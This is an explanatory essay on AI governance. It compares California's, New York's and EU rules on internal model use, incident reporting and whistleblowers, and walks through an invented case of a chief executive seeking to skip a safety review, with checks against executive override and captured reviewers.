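California, New York and the European Union all have rules on how developers manage the risks of models they use internally, which Delaney and colleagues compare. On internal use, the New York act has substantially the same text as California's. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
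|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Internal use | Publish an approach to managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries | Substantially the same | Tell the EU's AI Office how the company uses a model, including to develop other models |
| Insider threats | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights against people inside and outside it | Substantially the same | Protect against insider threats |
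| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who handle safety risks, and an anonymous channel at large developers | General state labour law | Signatories tell staff about their whistleblower policy, and an EU directive protects people who report breaches |

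Whether a developer must report a theft of model weights depends on how the rules define an incident. California's statute counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer copied a model and nobody was hurt, the company might have no duty under that law to report it. The EU Code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days.

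These laws mostly regulate the company rather than the people who run it. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so a chief executive who skipped a review could put the company in breach if the framework required it. If the review was only an internal custom, the law might not apply. Delaney and colleagues note that neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan a company must follow. A developer can also weaken its framework, although California requires it to publish a material change within 30 days and explain the reason.

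California's whistleblower rules come closest to dealing with executives' own conduct. Large developers must share reports from their anonymous channel with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but they need not share a report with anyone accused of wrongdoing in it. This exception partly fills the gap in Anthropic's framework, which has no special route for reports about the chief executive.

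The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and many engineers. A salesperson who saw the chief executive send an unreviewed model to a customer would have to rely on general employment law.

Company policy can help such people before they make a formal complaint. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches of its framework, which adds reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Employees who aren't sure whether an exception exists may be much more willing to ask informally than to accuse someone of a breach.

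Regulators can compel evidence that a company would not volunteer, but someone has to give them a reason to look. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the material behind METR's assessment, which would let legislators read what the public can't. Illinois has chosen a more routine method. According to Charnock and colleagues, its 2026 law SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

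### One request to skip a release review

An invented case shows how these checkers could work together. On a Monday, the chief executive of an AI developer wants to release an updated model by Thursday, because a competitor plans an announcement for Friday. The company's rules require a safety review that takes three weeks. He says a company lawyer has already decided the update doesn't need the review.

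| Step | What happens | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written request, Monday morning | The chief executive names the model, the rule, the tests he wants to postpone and his reason. The release team does nothing until it has this. | He gives the order by phone, and an employee is afraid to ask for it in writing. |
| Direct confirmation, Monday afternoon | The release manager asks the lawyer whether the rule covers this update. The lawyer replies in writing that it does. | The lawyer feels pressure to agree, or the manager accepts a forwarded summary. |
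| Second approval, Tuesday | A director on the board's safety committee hears separately from the chief executive and the head of the review board. She refuses a general release but allows a trial with 200 existing customers. | She owes her seat to the chief executive, or lacks the expertise to question him. |
| Dated exception, Wednesday | The company records which tests are missing, who may use the model, what extra monitoring applies and that permission ends in 21 days. | Somebody renews the exception every three weeks until it becomes the normal practice. |
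| Later review, within 21 days | The review board completes the missing tests. If it doesn't, access ends automatically. An outside reviewer checks the whole record at the end of the quarter. | Customers have come to depend on the model, and nobody wants to withdraw it. |

The release manager routinely confirms with the lawyer for everyone, so asking isn't an accusation. The manager also doesn't need to work out whether the chief executive lied or misunderstood the lawyer. That question is still unresolved in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo at OpenAI, where a similar check depended on one senior person deciding to make it.

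If the lawyer had replied that the rule didn't cover the update, the company wouldn't have needed an exception. It should still keep the written answer, because a series of lenient interpretations can narrow a rule without anyone revising it. The lawyer can record only the conclusion and keep the detailed reasoning in a separate privileged document.

The second approver needs her own information. Suppose that the lawyer, the director and the later reviewer would each catch a false claim 80% of the time. If they check it independently, the chance that all three miss it is

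0.2³ = 0.8%

If the director and the reviewer only read the lawyer's note, they will miss the claim whenever the lawyer does, so the chance that all three miss it is 20%. Their two signatures would add no further check. To avoid this, the director in the example speaks to the head of the review board herself.

The procedure suits a release that the company can reverse, such as the trial with 200 customers. The rules should not allow an exception to the review for a plan to publish a model's weights, or for any request to copy them outside the company's control.

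### Speed and secrecy

In the example, the procedure takes about two days and saves nearly three weeks for the 200 customers, so it is slow only compared with having no check. A company in a race may still object to waiting for a director to respond, so it could name a deputy and require one of them to respond within a few hours. It should also let staff take a model offline without anyone's approval, since an emergency often calls for more protection.

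Secrecy is a more serious concern, as it is for reviews of leaders' logs. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised workspaces, company-managed devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners already face a one-year restriction on working for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. The second approver in the example also needs very few secrets, because she has to know which tests are missing and why they matter, but not how the company trained the model.

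Outside evaluators' notes could be used against a developer in court, just as written findings about a leader's logs could. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. Voluntary schemes make this risk worse, because a developer that invites evaluators creates such evidence while a more secretive competitor does not. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers will largely have to accept the risk. Requiring every developer by law to admit evaluators would at least spread it evenly.

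### Captured reviewers and replaceable checkers

An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. METR's critical findings in May and November suggest that wanting to keep its access hasn't silenced it, and it helps that METR takes no payment. But the public sees only published reviews, and a developer with a veto over publication could block the harshest ones. Having Anthropic's trust approve the reviewers is better than leaving the choice to executives. A fixed-term agreement that the company couldn't end early over a finding it disliked would help more.

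The hardest problem is a founder who can replace the people meant to check him. The problem is worst where one person controls the votes, because the directors on any safety committee keep their seats only as long as he likes. Anthropic's founders have less power than that because the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the board, but they control the remaining seats, and an amendment could change the trust's role. Who can approve such an amendment therefore matters as much as the trust's current powers.

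A company can make replacing a checker slower and more visible. It could require 90 days' notice before removing the head of security, the second approver or an outside evaluator, and let that person send a statement to the regulator. A determined founder might still remove the person, but would have to do it in public, with time for staff, customers and investors to react.

Founders can't dismiss a regulator, which is the main advantage of putting these duties into law. But because California and New York mostly hold a developer to its own published plan, its leaders still write many of the rules the regulator will enforce. A legislature could partly fix this by requiring every plan to include a release review that the chief executive can't waive alone.
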